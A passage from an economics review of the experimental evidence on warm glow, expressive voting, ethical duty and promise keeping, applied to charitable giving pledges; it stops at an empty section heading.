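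A gift does have an effect, because every dollar a student gives to the charity saves the experimenter a dollar. A kind student might therefore give to help the experimenter, or because she thinks the experimenter wants her to. Economists call this second possibility an experimenter demand effect, and Crumpler and Grossman accept that their design can't exclude it. They point out that people outside the laboratory also give because somebody asked them to.

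These problems would make the estimate of warm glow too high, but it might also be too low. If people get satisfaction from having personally made a difference, as Arrow's account of giving suggests, fully offsetting a gift removes that satisfaction along with the outcome. Only the pleasure of handing over money remains. A donor who doesn't value that pleasure would give nothing in such a test, even if they would feel a strong warm glow from a gift that immunised a child.

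The result is hard to reconcile with the fire experiment. Someone with the weights that Vesterlund and colleagues estimated would give about 5% of her money if her gift were fully offset, but Crumpler and Grossman's students gave four times as much. Part of the explanation may be that a few people who care only about their own gift can raise the mean a good deal, and the fire experiment had eight of them. The students in the two experiments also gave to different causes, under different instructions.

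Other experimenters have separated the two motives by varying what a token costs the giver and how much it benefits other people. An altruist should give more when her token does others more good, while a pure warm-glow giver should respond only to the cost. Thomas Palfrey and Jeffrey Prisbrey found strong warm glow and no significant altruism in 1997. Jacob Goeree, Charles Holt and Susan Laury ran a similar experiment in 2002 and found altruism that warm glow couldn't explain. Crumpler and Grossman suspect that the designs explain the difference. Palfrey and Prisbrey varied the cost of giving over a wide range, while Goeree and his co-authors used only two costs, which made warm glow harder to detect.

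### Adding an option to take

Ferguson and Flynn (2016), in *Moral relativism as a disconnect between behavioural and experienced warm glow*, repeated the fully offset design with 74 students at the University of Nottingham. Each had £2 to divide, and the experimenter had set aside £2 for a charity of the student's choice. Half the students could only give, while the rest could also take some of the charity's £2 for themselves, which would actually leave the charity with less.

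Only one student took anything, yet the share of students who gave fell from 54% to 27%, and the average gift fell from 54p to about 25p. Under the usual models, an extra option that hardly anybody wanted shouldn't have affected the students, because they could still make every gift they could have made before, and each gift still gave them the same warm glow.

Ferguson and Flynn also asked the students how far good feelings explained their choice, for example whether it had made them feel good about themselves. Within each group, students who gave more reported better feelings. But the group that could also take money from the charity reported better feelings overall while giving less. They argue that this is because people judge an act against the alternatives. Leaving a charity's money alone feels like a decent act only when taking it is possible, so students who had resisted the temptation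 felt less need to give in order to feel good.

Experimenter demand might explain the drop in giving, since students given the chance to take money could infer that the experimenter doesn't expect generosity. It less easily explains why they also reported feeling better, because both groups answered the same questions. Kindness to the experimenter can't be the only reason for offset gifts, since a gift saved the experimenter just as much money in both groups.

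The evidence on feelings is weaker than the evidence on gifts. The difference in the students' combined ratings had a p-value of 0.099, and it became clear only after Ferguson and Flynn adjusted for how much each student had given. Even so, the fall in giving is a problem for estimating a single value of w. If w depends on what else a person could have done, a value measured with one set of options may not apply to another.

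### Brain imaging

In *Neural Responses to Taxation and Voluntary Giving Reveal Motives for Charitable Donations*, Harbaugh, Mayr and Burghart (2007) looked for the two motives in the brain. They gave 19 women $100 each and scanned their brains while showing them proposed transfers between their own account and that of a local food bank. Half the transfers were compulsory, like a tax, and the women could only acknowledge them. They could accept or reject the others. At the end, the experimenters carried out one transfer of each kind.

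In a study by Harbaugh and colleagues, activity rose in women's ventral striatum when a food bank gained money through a compulsory transfer. This region also responds when people receive money, food or drugs. Warm glow is unlikely to explain the response, because the women had not chosen to give. The researchers then used these compulsory trials to predict how often the women would give when they had a choice. Ten women had responded more strongly to the food bank's gains than to their own, and they agreed to give 58% of the time, compared with 31% for the other nine. This is good evidence of concern for the outcome, since the brain measurements and the decisions came from different trials.

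The evidence for warm glow comes from comparing voluntary transfers with compulsory ones. The women reported about 10% more satisfaction with the voluntary transfers, and their reward regions were more active. Some of this difference has nothing to do with giving, because the women refused 55% of the voluntary transfers that would have cost them money and so ended up with more of it. Harbaugh and colleagues corrected for this by counting each refused transfer as a change of zero, and a difference in activity remained in some of the regions.

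What remains could be a warm glow or the satisfaction of being in control. Harbaugh and colleagues cite earlier studies in which the same regions responded more to rewards that people had earned by their own actions than to rewards they received without acting. Their comparison also includes transfers that the women turned down, which were free choices too. A cleaner test would compare gifts that a woman agreed to make with identical gifts that she could not refuse. Nineteen women are also a small sample for drawing conclusions about donors in general.

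### From gifts to signatures

Most of these experiments make one person's contribution unusually important. The student in the fire experiment was the only person who could add to the foundation's gift, and Andreoni's students had two partners each. One signer among thousands has little effect on the total, so the high crowd-out in small laboratory groups doesn't show that signers are mainly moved by the outcome. The fully offset experiments are closer to a signer's situation. A campaign could copy them by finding a sponsor who promises to bring the total up to a fixed sum however many people sign. Anyone who understood this and signed anyway would have a w at least as large as her cost.

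Crowd-out also has to be measured differently when a pledge has a fixed size. A donor who would like to give 6% of her income can't reduce a 10% pledge to 6%, so other people's contributions can only affect whether she signs, and any crowd-out has to be measured in the number of signers. If the pledge needs a minimum number of signatures to succeed, other people's joining may instead make a person who cares only about the outcome more willing to join. For a pledge that needs 100 signatures, one more is much more likely to decide the result when 95 people have signed than when only a handful have. None of the crowd-out experiments tested a good of this kind.

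An entrepreneur who joins Founders Pledge does so voluntarily, but the law can then oblige her to pay years later, so her payment is partly voluntary and partly compulsory. People who vote for a tax are in a similar position. Harbaugh and colleagues asked whether such voters get a warm glow from the tax, and Mayr, Harbaugh and Tankersley discuss their motives in a handbook chapter on the neuroscience of giving. The results of Eckel and colleagues suggest that people can take credit for a payment they didn't choose if they see it as coming from their own money. An entrepreneur who chose to pay, even years earlier, presumably has a better claim to the credit.

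Andreoni listed influences on giving that the laboratory leaves out: sympathy, political or social commitment, peer pressure, and the moral satisfaction people associate with particular causes. He thought these might explain why crowd-out is so much lower in the field than in his experiment. Pledge organisers rely on the same influences, so the laboratory estimates probably understate the private benefits of signing. The estimates also can't separate the benefit of having contributed from the benefit of having publicly taken a side.

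## Expressive benefits: the case of voting

Elections come close to isolating the benefit of taking a side, because a voter gives no money and so can't take pride in the size of her gift. She also has little reason to expect her vote to change the result. Riker and Ordeshook began with the puzzle of why people vote when the cost, C, usually exceeds the benefit they can expect from changing the result, pB. Their formula for the reward from voting is pB − C + D, where D is w applied to turnout.

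For a voter who thinks only of herself, pB is tiny in a national election. Tyran and Wagner (2016), in *Experimental Evidence on Expressive Voting*, cite an estimate that one vote had, on average, a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 American presidential election. If voting takes $20 worth of her time, her candidate's victory would have to be worth $1.2 billion to her for pB to match that. Concern for other people raises pB. Suppose she thinks the better president is worth $100 to each of 300 million Americans, and she values a dollar to a stranger at one cent. B is then $300 million and pB is $5. That would justify a short walk to the polling station, but D would have to make up the difference if she had to queue for an afternoon.

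### Turning out and taking a side

In the study of voting, D stands for "citizen duty". A sense of duty can lead a citizen to vote, but it gives her no reason to pick one candidate over another. An expressive benefit comes from supporting a particular side, so it can influence both whether she votes and how. Geoffrey Brennan and Loren Lomasky developed this idea at length in their 1993 book *Democracy and Decision*. Brennan and James Buchanan had earlier compared voters to the crowd at a match, who cheer to show loyalty rather than to make the home team win.

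If e is the expressive benefit of voting for a given side, a voter's private benefit is w = D + e. D is the same whichever side she picks, so it cancels out when she compares them. A voter with D = 5 and e = 0 votes for the side she wants to win, while a voter with D = 0 and e = 5 for one side may vote for it even if she would be sorry to see it win, provided her vote is unlikely to matter.

Some private benefits of joining are not expressive. Hamlin and Jennings (2011), in *Expressive Political Behaviour*, distinguish benefits that come from consuming something from benefits that come from what an act means. The cheap insurance that unions offered their members rewarded them for joining but expressed nothing. Hamlin and Jennings also argue that expression needs at least an intended audience, which can be the person herself. Even a secret vote can serve public expression, because someone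 who praises a party in front of others may vote for it to avoid being a hypocrite.

Economists disagree about what counts as expressive utility. Hillman (2009), in *Expressive behavior in economics and politics*, ties it to confirming an identity, such as that of a generous person, and stresses that the identity need not be accurate. For example, a miser can enjoy voting for generous welfare benefits. Hamlin and Jennings count identity as one of several sources, along with respect for duty. Keeping duty separate is more useful for predicting votes, because duty can't change which side a person supports.

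Suppose a voter prefers candidate A to B and B to C, in an election that A can't win. If she votes out of duty and also cares about the result, she votes for B to keep C out. If she enjoys supporting A, she votes for A, because switching to B would almost certainly not affect the result. Voters who abandon hopeless candidates therefore seem to count against the expressive account. Hamlin and Jennings report two replies by Brennan. A voter may think it frivolous to back someone who is sure to lose, or she may get more satisfaction from booing C than from cheering A. These replies defend the theory, but it then fits a vote for A and a vote for B equally well, so it no longer predicts which she will choose.

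Most pledges offer only one side, so a count of signatures can't separate duty from expression. A choice between pledges could, because a person who feels a duty to give can satisfy it with any giving pledge, or by giving without one. If she wants to stand up for highly effective charities, she can do that by signing the 10% Pledge, but not by promising money to her old school.

### The charity of the uncharitable

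In 1971 the economist Gordon Tullock described how a group might vote for a generous policy that none of its members would pay for alone. Suppose a proposal would tax each voter 100 and give the money to charity, and saying yes gives a voter an expressive benefit worth 1. If someone asks her to donate 100 by herself, she refuses, because she would give up 100 for a benefit of 1. In a vote where she has a 1 in 1,000 chance of deciding the result, saying yes has an expected cost of 0.10, so she says yes. She votes yes whenever her chance of deciding the result is below 1 in 100.

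The group size this requires depends on how likely she thinks the others are to say yes. If each is as likely to say yes as no, it takes about 6,400 of them for the chance of a tie to fall below 1 in 100. If each is 60% likely to say yes, it takes about a hundred.

If all the voters are like her, they all say yes, and each ends up 99 worse off than without the proposal. This is a Nash equilibrium, because a voter who switched to no would lose her expressive benefit and change nothing else. Hillman gives a version with two voters, in which saying yes brings a voter 1, the transfer costs each voter 2, and it goes ahead only if both say yes. Each voter would like to say yes while the other says no, and with two people this can be a stable result in which nobody loses anything. In a large election nobody can count on being the one who blocks the transfer, so everyone says yes and loses 1.

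Tyran and Wagner suggest that something like this happened in Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. Some people who had voted to leave, out of patriotism or in protest, later said they would have voted to remain if they had known that leaving could happen. Hillman argues that regret about one's vote is evidence of expressive voting, because a different vote wouldn't have changed the result. But a voter can also regret her share in something that millions of people did together, which is closer to regretting a failure of duty.

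Low stakes reduce what a voter gives up by expressing herself, but she may do so even when the stakes are high. If Tullock's voter valued saying yes at 150, she would give the 100 even if the decision were entirely hers. Hamlin and Jennings make the same point about a committee. A member may favour one option for its results and another for what it stands for. Even if she had the only vote, she might choose the second, or a third option that balances the two. Adding members pushes her towards the option she prefers to express.

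An ordinary pledge doesn't offer Tullock's discount. A voter pays the tax if the proposal passes, even if she said no, so saying yes adds almost nothing to what she expects to pay. A signer of the 10% Pledge pays because she signed, and showing support costs her the full c however many others have joined. Tullock's argument therefore predicts that a vote to tax everyone will attract more support than a pledge to donate the same sum. (A conditional pledge lies in between, because a signature costs nothing if too few people sign.)

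### Can the extra term explain anything?

Riker and Ordeshook faced the objection that a private term of unknown size, such as their D, can fit any behaviour. Critics of rational-choice theory, including Donald Green and Ian Shapiro, have made the same objection to expressive motives. In *Voting Expressively*, Borah (2019) objects more narrowly that most models simply add a term to the voter's utility function without explaining where it comes from, which implies that the benefit is unique to voting.

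One reply is that a theory can leave the size of the expressive benefit e unknown and still predict how votes will change. If e doesn't depend on p, the chance of being decisive, people should vote more often for the side they enjoy supporting as p falls. Voters who care only about the result should not. Suppose passing a proposal would give a voter a moral benefit of M and cost her L in money. Her expected gain from voting yes is p(M − L), so she votes yes if M exceeds L and no if L exceeds M, whatever the value of p. Only a voter with a benefit that p does not multiply has a reason to switch as p changes. Economists call this explanation of why votes change with p the low-cost theory of expressive voting.

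Brennan and Lomasky used turnout as a different test. They noted that the chance of a tie rises "multi-billionfold" as a presidential election becomes closer. If people voted only to influence the result, turnout should jump in close elections, but they found no consistent relationship between closeness and turnout in American presidential elections since 1940. Clark and Lee (2018), in *The Brennan–Lomasky Test of Expressive Voting*, accept the conclusion but not the argument. With 100 million voters who are each equally likely to choose either candidate, the chance of a tie is about 1 in 12,500. If each is 51% likely to choose the favourite, the chance is effectively zero. Even at the higher chance, someone whose vote costs $20 would need to gain $250,000 from the result to justify voting. On those grounds she should stay at home in both elections, so the test can't show that she is voting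 for another reason.

These calculations also assume that the voter knows exactly how likely everyone else is to support each candidate. Suppose she knows only that the favourite will get between 45% and 55% of 100 million votes. That leaves about 10 million possible totals, and if all are equally likely, the chance of a tie is 1 in 10 million. The chance is the same if the range is 46% to 56%. For a voter with realistic uncertainty, the closeness of the race changes p much less than Brennan and Lomasky supposed.

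If turnout does rise a little in close elections, this wouldn't settle the matter either, because close elections attract more attention. Brennan and Lomasky noted that close matches attract more spectators too. Julio Rotemberg derives higher turnout in close elections from the pleasure people take in finding that others agree with them. The choice of side is a better test because D and the cost of voting don't affect it.

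Expressive theories also differ from outcome-based theories on why people abstain. Someone who votes to influence the result has no reason to vote if the candidates are equally good for her, even if she likes both. If she votes to express herself, she stays home when neither candidate is close enough to her views, even if one is clearly worse. Hillman cites a study by Joel Guttman and colleagues, which found in survey data from the 1976 American presidential election that distance from the candidates determined who abstained. A pledge whose wording strikes people as wrong could lose signers in the same way, even among people who would welcome its results.

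Another reply explains where the benefit comes from. Hamlin and Jennings (2009), in an earlier draft of *Expressive Political Behaviour*, report the political scientist Keith Dowding's view that critics are unfair to call expressive theories empty but right to want deeper reasons. Borah offers such a reason, starting from experiments in which people can't share a sum of money with a stranger but can give the stranger a chance of getting all of it. Many give away a small chance, though someone who would rather keep the money and cares only about who gets it should give away none.

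Borah's explanation is that people judge a choice partly by what happens and partly by what the choice made possible, and that they overweight small chances in the second judgement. Suppose a woman values $20 at 20 if she keeps it and at 12 if the stranger gets it, with half of that 12 coming from each judgement. Giving the stranger a 1% chance of the money lowers her own expected value by 0.20. The first judgement adds 6 × 0.01 = 0.06. If she treats the 1% chance as 5% in the second judgement, that adds another 6 × 0.05 = 0.30. The total gain of 0.36 exceeds the loss, so she gives away the 1% chance. She wouldn't give away the whole $20, because she would gain only 12.

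Voting for a generous policy when one expects the vote to make no difference has the same structure, so Borah's theory explains both kinds of choice with the same preferences. The theory also predicts that the expressive gain disappears when a vote has no chance of counting, because in Borah's formula the gain comes from having given a good result some chance. With a fixed e, a fan would still cheer, because the gain wouldn't depend on that chance.

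### Ethical voters

Feddersen and Sandroni (2006), in *A Theory of Participation in Elections*, instead explain where the duty to vote comes from. In their model, voting takes effort and no single vote decides the result. Some "ethical" citizens work out which rule would be best if everyone like them followed it, given how everyone else behaves, and want to do their duty by following that rule.

Suppose 1,000 people support the same side, and their costs of voting are spread evenly from 0 to 10. If their side needs 300 votes to win, the rule that produces them at the lowest total cost is "vote if it costs you 3 or less". The table shows how the duty to vote changes with the number of votes needed and the value of winning.

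| Votes needed | Gain to each supporter from winning | Cheapest winning rule | Total cost of the rule | Total gain | Supporters with a duty to vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 10 | Vote if it costs 3 or less | 450 | 10,000 | 300 |
| 600 | 10 | Vote if it costs 6 or less | 1,800 | 10,000 | 600 |
| 300 | 1 | Vote if it costs 3 or less | 450 | 1,000 | 300 |
| 600 | 1 | Vote if it costs 6 or less | 1,800 | 1,000 | None |

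A supporter whose voting cost is 5 has a duty to vote only when the group needs 600 votes and victory is worth 10 to each supporter. With a fixed D of 3, exactly 300 people would vote in all four cases. The example simplifies the theory by holding the other side's turnout constant. When both sides have ethical voters, each side's best rule depends on how many people follow the other side's rule.

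The model only partly answers the emptiness objection. It still assumes that people get something from doing their duty, and that this is worth at least 3 to the supporter whose vote costs 3. But it specifies in advance when the duty applies, and it predicts that turnout responds to costs and stakes as if voters were acting strategically, although nobody expects their vote to decide the election.

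Ethical voters also avoid Tullock's trap. If everyone in his group followed a rule of voting yes, each member would pay 100 for an expressive benefit of 1, so a voter who asked which rule was best for the group would vote no. If she also counted the people the charity helps, she might vote yes, but then she would also want the proposal to pass.

Applied to pledges, the theory implies that a sense of duty should weaken once a pledge has enough signers. If a pledge needs 100 signatures from 1,000 people, then under the best rule only the hundred or so who find it easiest to join should sign. Those who find it hard to join can stay out without failing in their duty. A warm-glow giver, by contrast, enjoys giving however many others give. Alger and Laslier (2021), in *Homo moralis goes to the voting booth*, explore a related explanation of turnout based on Kantian morality, in which a person gives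 some weight to what would happen if others acted as she does.

### Experiments on the chance of being decisive

Tullock's thought experiment is hard to run as he described it. Moving from a lone donor to a group of voters lowers the chance of being decisive, but it also means each person's yes vote may cost others money, and it multiplies the sum the charity receives. In 1992 John Carter and Stephen Guerette avoided these problems by having each participant decide alone whether to donate part of $2, with either a high or a low probability that the choice would count. They found no clear support for the low-cost theory.

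In 1996, Alastair Fischer asked a class of 82 students whether one of them, drawn at random, should keep 200 Australian dollars or give it to charity. The students answered under several rules. Under one, the other students' votes decided, so the student drawn had no influence over her own money. Across the whole class, students with no influence were not significantly more generous than students with some. The difference was significant only among the 20 students who ever changed their answer, and that comparison leaves out the 62 whose answers showed no effect.

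In *Voting when money and morals conflict*, Tyran (2004) used a real vote and asked participants what they expected from the others. The 220 students, in groups of 10 or 30, each had about $10 and voted on whether their group should give its money to charity. If enough people voted yes, everyone had to give in one version, while only the yes voters had to give in the other. The second version is a conditional pledge. Tyran varied the share of yes votes needed from 1% to 99%.

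The low-cost theory predicts that, when everyone must give, people will say yes more often if they expect the result to be far above or below the required share, because their own vote is then unlikely to matter. Tyran instead found that people said yes more often when they expected more of the others to say yes, whether or not this made their own vote less important. In an earlier draft of *Voting when Money and Morals Conflict*, Tyran suggested that expectations affect the benefits of expressing support rather than its costs, as people may enjoy backing a popular cause.

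Another possibility is that people who favour a proposal assume that others do too. Egbert and Bischoff, in *Voting Experiments*, repeated Tyran's experiment with new treatments and found evidence for this false-consensus effect but none for bandwagon voting. In 2013, however, Bischoff and Egbert ran eight referenda with 418 participants and told them how often people had approved donations in earlier votes. Participants were more likely to support charities that had been popular. This is harder to explain as people projecting their own views onto others, because the information came from the experimenters. Bischoff and Egbert also found that people voted for donations more often when they thought their vote was less likely to be decisive, as the low-cost theory predicts.

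Feddersen, Gailmard and Sandroni (2009), in *Moral Bias in Large Elections*, directly controlled the chance of being decisive. They tested 104 people in groups of 4 to 24, in which only some members could vote. Option A gave the group a larger total payoff, shared more equally, while option B paid the voters more. Voters could pay a small fee to vote or abstain for free. The experimenters then drew one voter at random and carried out that person's choice for the whole group, or tossed a coin if that person had abstained. Each voter's chance of being decisive was therefore known exactly, and it ranged from 9% to 100%.

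As the chance of being decisive fell, votes for B dropped steeply and votes for A rose slightly. Self-interest explains the fall in votes for B, because a small chance of earning more doesn't justify paying to vote. The rise in votes for A is better evidence of expressive voting, because an altruist who only wanted A to win would also have had less reason to pay to vote. Even so, fewer than half of those who voted chose A.

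Carelessness could also explain generous votes that hardly count. When a vote has almost no effect, a mistake matters little, and people who choose at random will sometimes choose the generous option. In 2012 Moses Shayo and Alon Harel tested this with 360 people in groups of six. Each group voted on how to divide $50 among four of its members, while the other two voted with no money at stake. Besides an equal and an unequal division, voters could choose a third option that left three of the four worse off without making the deciding voter any richer. Careless voters should sometimes choose this option too, which helps to distinguish mistakes from expression.

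Among the four members with money at stake, 29% voted for the equal division when their chance of being decisive was 24%, and 40% did so when it was 0.01%, a difference significant only at the 10% level. With a 0.01% chance, voting for the equal division would have had an expected cost of only half a cent even if the full $50 had depended on the vote. The 60% who didn't vote for it evidently got less than half a cent's worth of satisfaction from supporting equality, or else preferred to vote for their own interest. The two members with nothing at stake supported the equal division 75% to 100% of the time, whatever their chance of being decisive.

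Emir Kamenica and Louisa Egan Brad (2014) found, with 459 participants, that the chance of being decisive didn't affect support for redistribution. They gave the members of nine-person groups $5, $10 or $15 each and asked whether to equalise the money, using either a majority vote or a randomly drawn decision-maker. About 49% of all choices favoured equality. Participants' political ideology had some influence on their choices. If people support redistribution to express an ideology, this influence should have grown as their votes became less likely to be decisive, but it didn't.

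The stakes may explain part of this. Nobody in these groups could lose as much as $10 from equalising, so a person who would pay $10 to stand by her principles would vote the same way whether her vote was certain to count or certain not to. Tullock's example assumed a cost a hundred times larger than the benefit, and few laboratories can reproduce that ratio. Kamenica and Egan Brad's result is therefore strong evidence that votes in small-stakes decisions often reflect what people want to happen, but weaker evidence about votes on a tax that takes a noticeable part of people's income.

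Tyran and Wagner reviewed nine experiments and judged that two clearly support the low-cost theory (Feddersen and colleagues, 2009, and Bischoff and Egbert, 2013), three support it weakly and four don't support it. This count slightly overstates the support for the theory, because one of the three weakly supportive studies found a difference in the predicted direction that wasn't statistically significant.

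The reviewers attribute much of the disagreement to the designs. In experiments with majority voting, researchers usually can't set the chance of being decisive, so they rely on what participants say they expect. Drawing one voter at random solves that problem, but it makes people think about probabilities that ordinary voters ignore and gives one person full responsibility for the result. People who share responsibility with other voters may feel freer to be selfish, which would push votes in the opposite direction from Tullock's prediction.

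### Larger electorates and votes that can't count

The groups in these experiments were tiny compared with a real electorate. Morton and Tyran (2012), in *Ethical versus Selfish Motivations and Turnout in Small and Large Electorates*, recruited non-students and ran elections with 6 to 600 voters. With 6 voters split evenly between two parties, a vote had about a 78% chance of affecting the outcome. With 300 voters split two to one, a majority member's vote had about a one-in-a-trillion chance. In some elections one party's victory would produce a fairer result and a larger total payoff, and in others neither party was clearly the ethical choice. Comparing the two kinds of election let them estimate how many apparently generous votes were mistakes.

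Morton and Tyran found that 9% to 15% of the voters who would earn more under the other party voted for the ethical one. But this share didn't rise with the size of the electorate, and neither did abstention. Most people voted for the party that paid them most even when their vote was practically certain not to affect the result. They conclude that these voters got a selfish kind of satisfaction from the act itself. If they are right, voters may get an expressive benefit from favouring their own interests, and experiments that treat the generous option as the expressive one would miss it.

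Some voters also supported the likely winner against their own interests. Among people whose party was both the ethical choice and the minority's choice, about 10% to 15% voted for the majority's party. These votes roughly offset the help ethical voters gave the fairer side. The expressive benefit can therefore depend on how many others take the same side, which a constant e does not capture.

People may also misjudge the chance that their vote will be decisive. Ingolf Dittmann and colleagues asked how much participants would pay for the right to vote. Tyran and Wagner report that the answers were consistent with voters caring about the result and overestimating their influence on it, but not with purely instrumental or purely expressive motives.

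French presidential elections offer a test outside the laboratory, because voters in some overseas territories voted after exit polls from mainland France had become public. Tyran and Wagner reason that a vote there could no longer change the result. They cite an estimate by Rebecca Morton and colleagues that the news reduced turnout there by about 11%, though many people still voted.

These remaining votes are hard to explain by concern for the result, unless the voters doubted the exit polls. They are also a problem for Borah's version of expressive voting, because a vote that can't affect the result doesn't make any outcome even slightly more likely. Either a fixed expressive benefit or a sense of duty would explain them. The fall in turnout doesn't clearly show what motivated the people who stayed at home. Some may have wanted to influence the result, while others may have found a finished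 contest dull.

Another way to test for expressive benefits is to change what a vote means to the voter without changing the chance that it is decisive. *Self-Signaling in Moral Voting* (Mechtenberg, Perino and colleagues) does this in a two-wave survey about the Horncow Initiative, a Swiss proposal to subsidise farmers who don't remove their animals' horns. Some voters read a message designed to make a yes vote a stronger signal of their own moral character. The message gave no new information about what the subsidy would achieve and didn't appeal to a moral rule. These voters agreed more with the arguments for the initiative and were more likely to expect to vote yes.

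Concern for the result can't easily explain this, and neither can a general duty to vote, which would apply equally to both sides. The message may have worked by changing how voters saw themselves, in which case the benefit is to their self-image. But since the voters also agreed more with the arguments in favour afterwards, some may have come to want the initiative to pass. A pledge campaign that tells people what signing says about them could have the same two effects, and a rise in signatures alone wouldn't show which was responsible.

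## Commitment: the value of giving one's word and the cost of breaking it

Warm glow, expressive benefit and the satisfaction of doing one's duty all leave a person feeling better for having joined. The economist Amartya Sen argued that people sometimes act without expecting to feel better. His *Rational Fools* (1977) criticized the assumption that people always pursue their own interest, and distinguished two ways of departing from it, sympathy and commitment.

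Suppose two people learn that soldiers are torturing prisoners. One feels sympathy: the news makes her sick, so other people's suffering lowers her own welfare. The other feels no worse but shows commitment, because she thinks torture is wrong and is ready to do something to stop it. Sen thought acting on sympathy is egoistic in one sense, since a sympathetic person who relieves another's pain also relieves her own. Peter and Schmid (2005), in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*, treat narrow self-interest as a separate motive, in which a person's welfare depends only on the goods she enjoys herself.

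In the condition for joining, pB + w ≥ c, sympathy mostly raises B, because a sympathetic person feels better whenever a pledge succeeds. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, distinguishes having this feeling from acting in order to have it. Someone who signs a pledge only out of this second kind of sympathy would not sign if she expected no comfort from helping.

Sen defined commitment in two ways. In the narrower sense, a person acts from commitment when she chooses something she believes will leave her worse off than an available alternative. The wider sense also includes choices that happen to be best for her, as long as this isn't why she makes them. The test is whether she would have made the same choice if she had expected it not to be best for her. A woman who enjoys signing a pledge but would have signed even without enjoying it is acting from commitment in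 this wider sense. Peacock concludes that a choice counts as commitment because of the reason for it, whatever its effect on the person's welfare.

### Whether commitment fits in a utility function

In the earlier pledge, signing costs 5 and the expected gain from influencing the result is 1. If a woman signs, an economist can describe her choice by setting w at 4 or more, whether she signed for the warm glow or from commitment. If a utility function only records what a person would choose, it can easily represent commitment.

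A utility function that counts commitment as a benefit doesn't measure how well off the signer is. Suppose signing leaves her 4 units worse off before any satisfaction she gets from it. A warm glow worth 4 would make up for that loss, but if she signs from commitment and gets no satisfaction, she remains 4 units worse off. Sen wrote that commitment "drives a wedge between personal choice and personal welfare". If an analyst used this function to add up the benefits of a campaign with 1,000 such signers, the total would include 4,000 units of satisfaction that nobody felt.

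The two signers would also respond differently if the organisers made signing less pleasant, for example by dropping the celebration that goes with it. People who sign for the glow would drop out, while committed people would still sign. Raising the cost is a less useful test, because most commitments, like warm glow, probably give way if the cost is high enough. A finite w can describe anyone except a person who would sign at any cost.

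Sen wanted a richer description of preferences, in which a person ranks her own rankings. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012), a commentary on Sen's *Rational Fools*, gives the example of a person who prefers lamb but wishes she preferred vegetarian food, and who may order the vegetables for that reason. John Harsanyi had earlier given each person two rankings, one ethical and one subjective. Sen objected that we can't tell from these rankings what a person will do when they conflict.

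Sen's proposal doesn't fully answer that question either, since many people who wish they liked vegetables still order the lamb. Sen accepted that observing choices can't establish how common commitment is, and that economists would need other evidence, including introspection and discussion. Olson left moral motives out of his explanations for a similar reason, although Sen drew the opposite conclusion.

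### Two meanings of "commitment utility"

A pledge involves a narrower kind of commitment, giving one's word. Commitment utility here means the payoff from having given one's word, together with the cost a person feels on breaking it. In *Temptation and Self-Control*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2001) use the term differently, for the value of an option when it is the only one on the menu.

Their theory gives each option x a commitment utility u(x) and a temptation value v(x). The value of a menu A is

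U(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y),

where x and y each range over everything on the menu. The person chooses the option with the highest u + v, and she pays a cost of self-control whenever this isn't the most tempting one.

Suppose a donor in January is thinking about a gift she could make in December. Giving has a commitment utility of 10 and no temptation value. Keeping the money has a commitment utility of 4 and a temptation value of 5. If she can do either in December, she gives, because 10 is more than 4 + 5. But resisting temptation lowers her utility by 5, so she ends up with 5. With a binding pledge that removed the option of keeping the money, she would end up with 10. If the temptation value of keeping the money were 8 instead, she would keep it and end up with 4, so a binding pledge would raise her utility by 6.

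A binding pledge helps this donor even if she attaches no value to her word, because it removes the option of keeping the money. A revocable pledge leaves that option open, so it helps her only if breaking the pledge would be unpleasant enough to make keeping the money less attractive.

### Why people keep promises

Let k be the loss a person feels when she breaks her word. Suppose she gets a benefit of 3 from contributing, and contributing costs 5. Without a pledge she would keep the money. If she has pledged and k is 3, she pays, because paying leaves her 2 worse off and breaking her word would leave her 3 worse off.

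The cost of breaking one's word is therefore a reason to pay but not to sign. A person who foresees this will sign only if something else is worth at least 2 to her, such as the pleasure of giving her word or the chance of deciding the result. On its own, a high k should make careful people reluctant to sign but make those who have signed more likely to pay.

Economists have two main explanations of k, the cost of breaking one's word. One is that people value keeping their word for its own sake. The other is that they feel guilty about disappointing others, in which case a promise matters because it leads someone to expect something.

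Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg proposed the guilt explanation in 2006 and tested it with a two-player game. The first player could end the game, which gave each player $5, or trust the second player. The second player could then take $14 and leave the first with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die, which gave the first player $12 unless it came up one. A first player who received nothing couldn't tell whether the cause was bad luck or the second player's choice, so a selfish choice couldn't harm the second player's reputation. When second players could send a message beforehand, 67% chose to roll, compared with 44% when they couldn't.

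Guilt can explain this. Rolling costs the second player $4 and gives the first player $10 on average. Suppose she feels guilt worth 60 cents for every dollar he falls short of what he expected. If she thinks he puts the chance of her rolling at 50%, she believes he expects $5. Taking the $14 would then cause her guilt worth $3, which is less than the $4 she would lose by rolling, so she takes it. If a promise raises his estimate to 80%, he expects $8, her guilt would be worth $4.80, and she rolls. Charness and Dufwenberg found that the second players who rolled tended to believe that their partners expected it. But she would also have rolled, whatever he expected, if she valued keeping her word at $5.

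Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, tested whether people keep promises out of guilt at disappointing expectations or because they gave their word. Pairs of participants exchanged messages before learning which of them would make the decision. Vanberg then moved some of the deciders to new partners, without telling the new partners. A decider who had moved could see whether her new partner had received a promise from somebody else. Such a partner expected as much as one the decider had promised herself, so guilt should have made her equally generous to both. Deciders were more generous when the promise was their own, and another person's promise made no difference to them. Vanberg concluded that people have "a preference for promise keeping per se".

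Chance decided who moved, so generous people making more promises doesn't explain the result. The result is still compatible with a narrower form of guilt, in which people mind disappointing only the expectations they have raised themselves. Florian Ederer and Alexander Stremitzer found evidence of this in 2017. They varied the odds that a promiser would be able to keep her promise, which changed how much her partner expected. Promisers who were able to keep their promises did so more often when their partners had expected more. By contrast, in 2010 Tore Ellingsen and his co-authors told people exactly what their partners expected, in games without promises, and found almost no relationship between those expectations and generosity. The experiments are consistent with each other if people care about expectations mainly when they have given their word.

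Another limit of Vanberg's design is that both partners could make promises before either knew who would decide, so many pairs had in effect made an agreement. Someone who signs the 10% Pledge makes a one-sided promise, often to nobody in particular. She would still pay if she had a taste for keeping her word, but guilt would lead her to pay only if she thought somebody was counting on the money. Guilt is also less stable, because charities that see many signers break their pledges will expect less from the rest, who then have less to feel guilty about. A charity strengthens this guilt when it tells signers it has already budgeted for their gifts.

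### Benefit at the decision and benefit at payment

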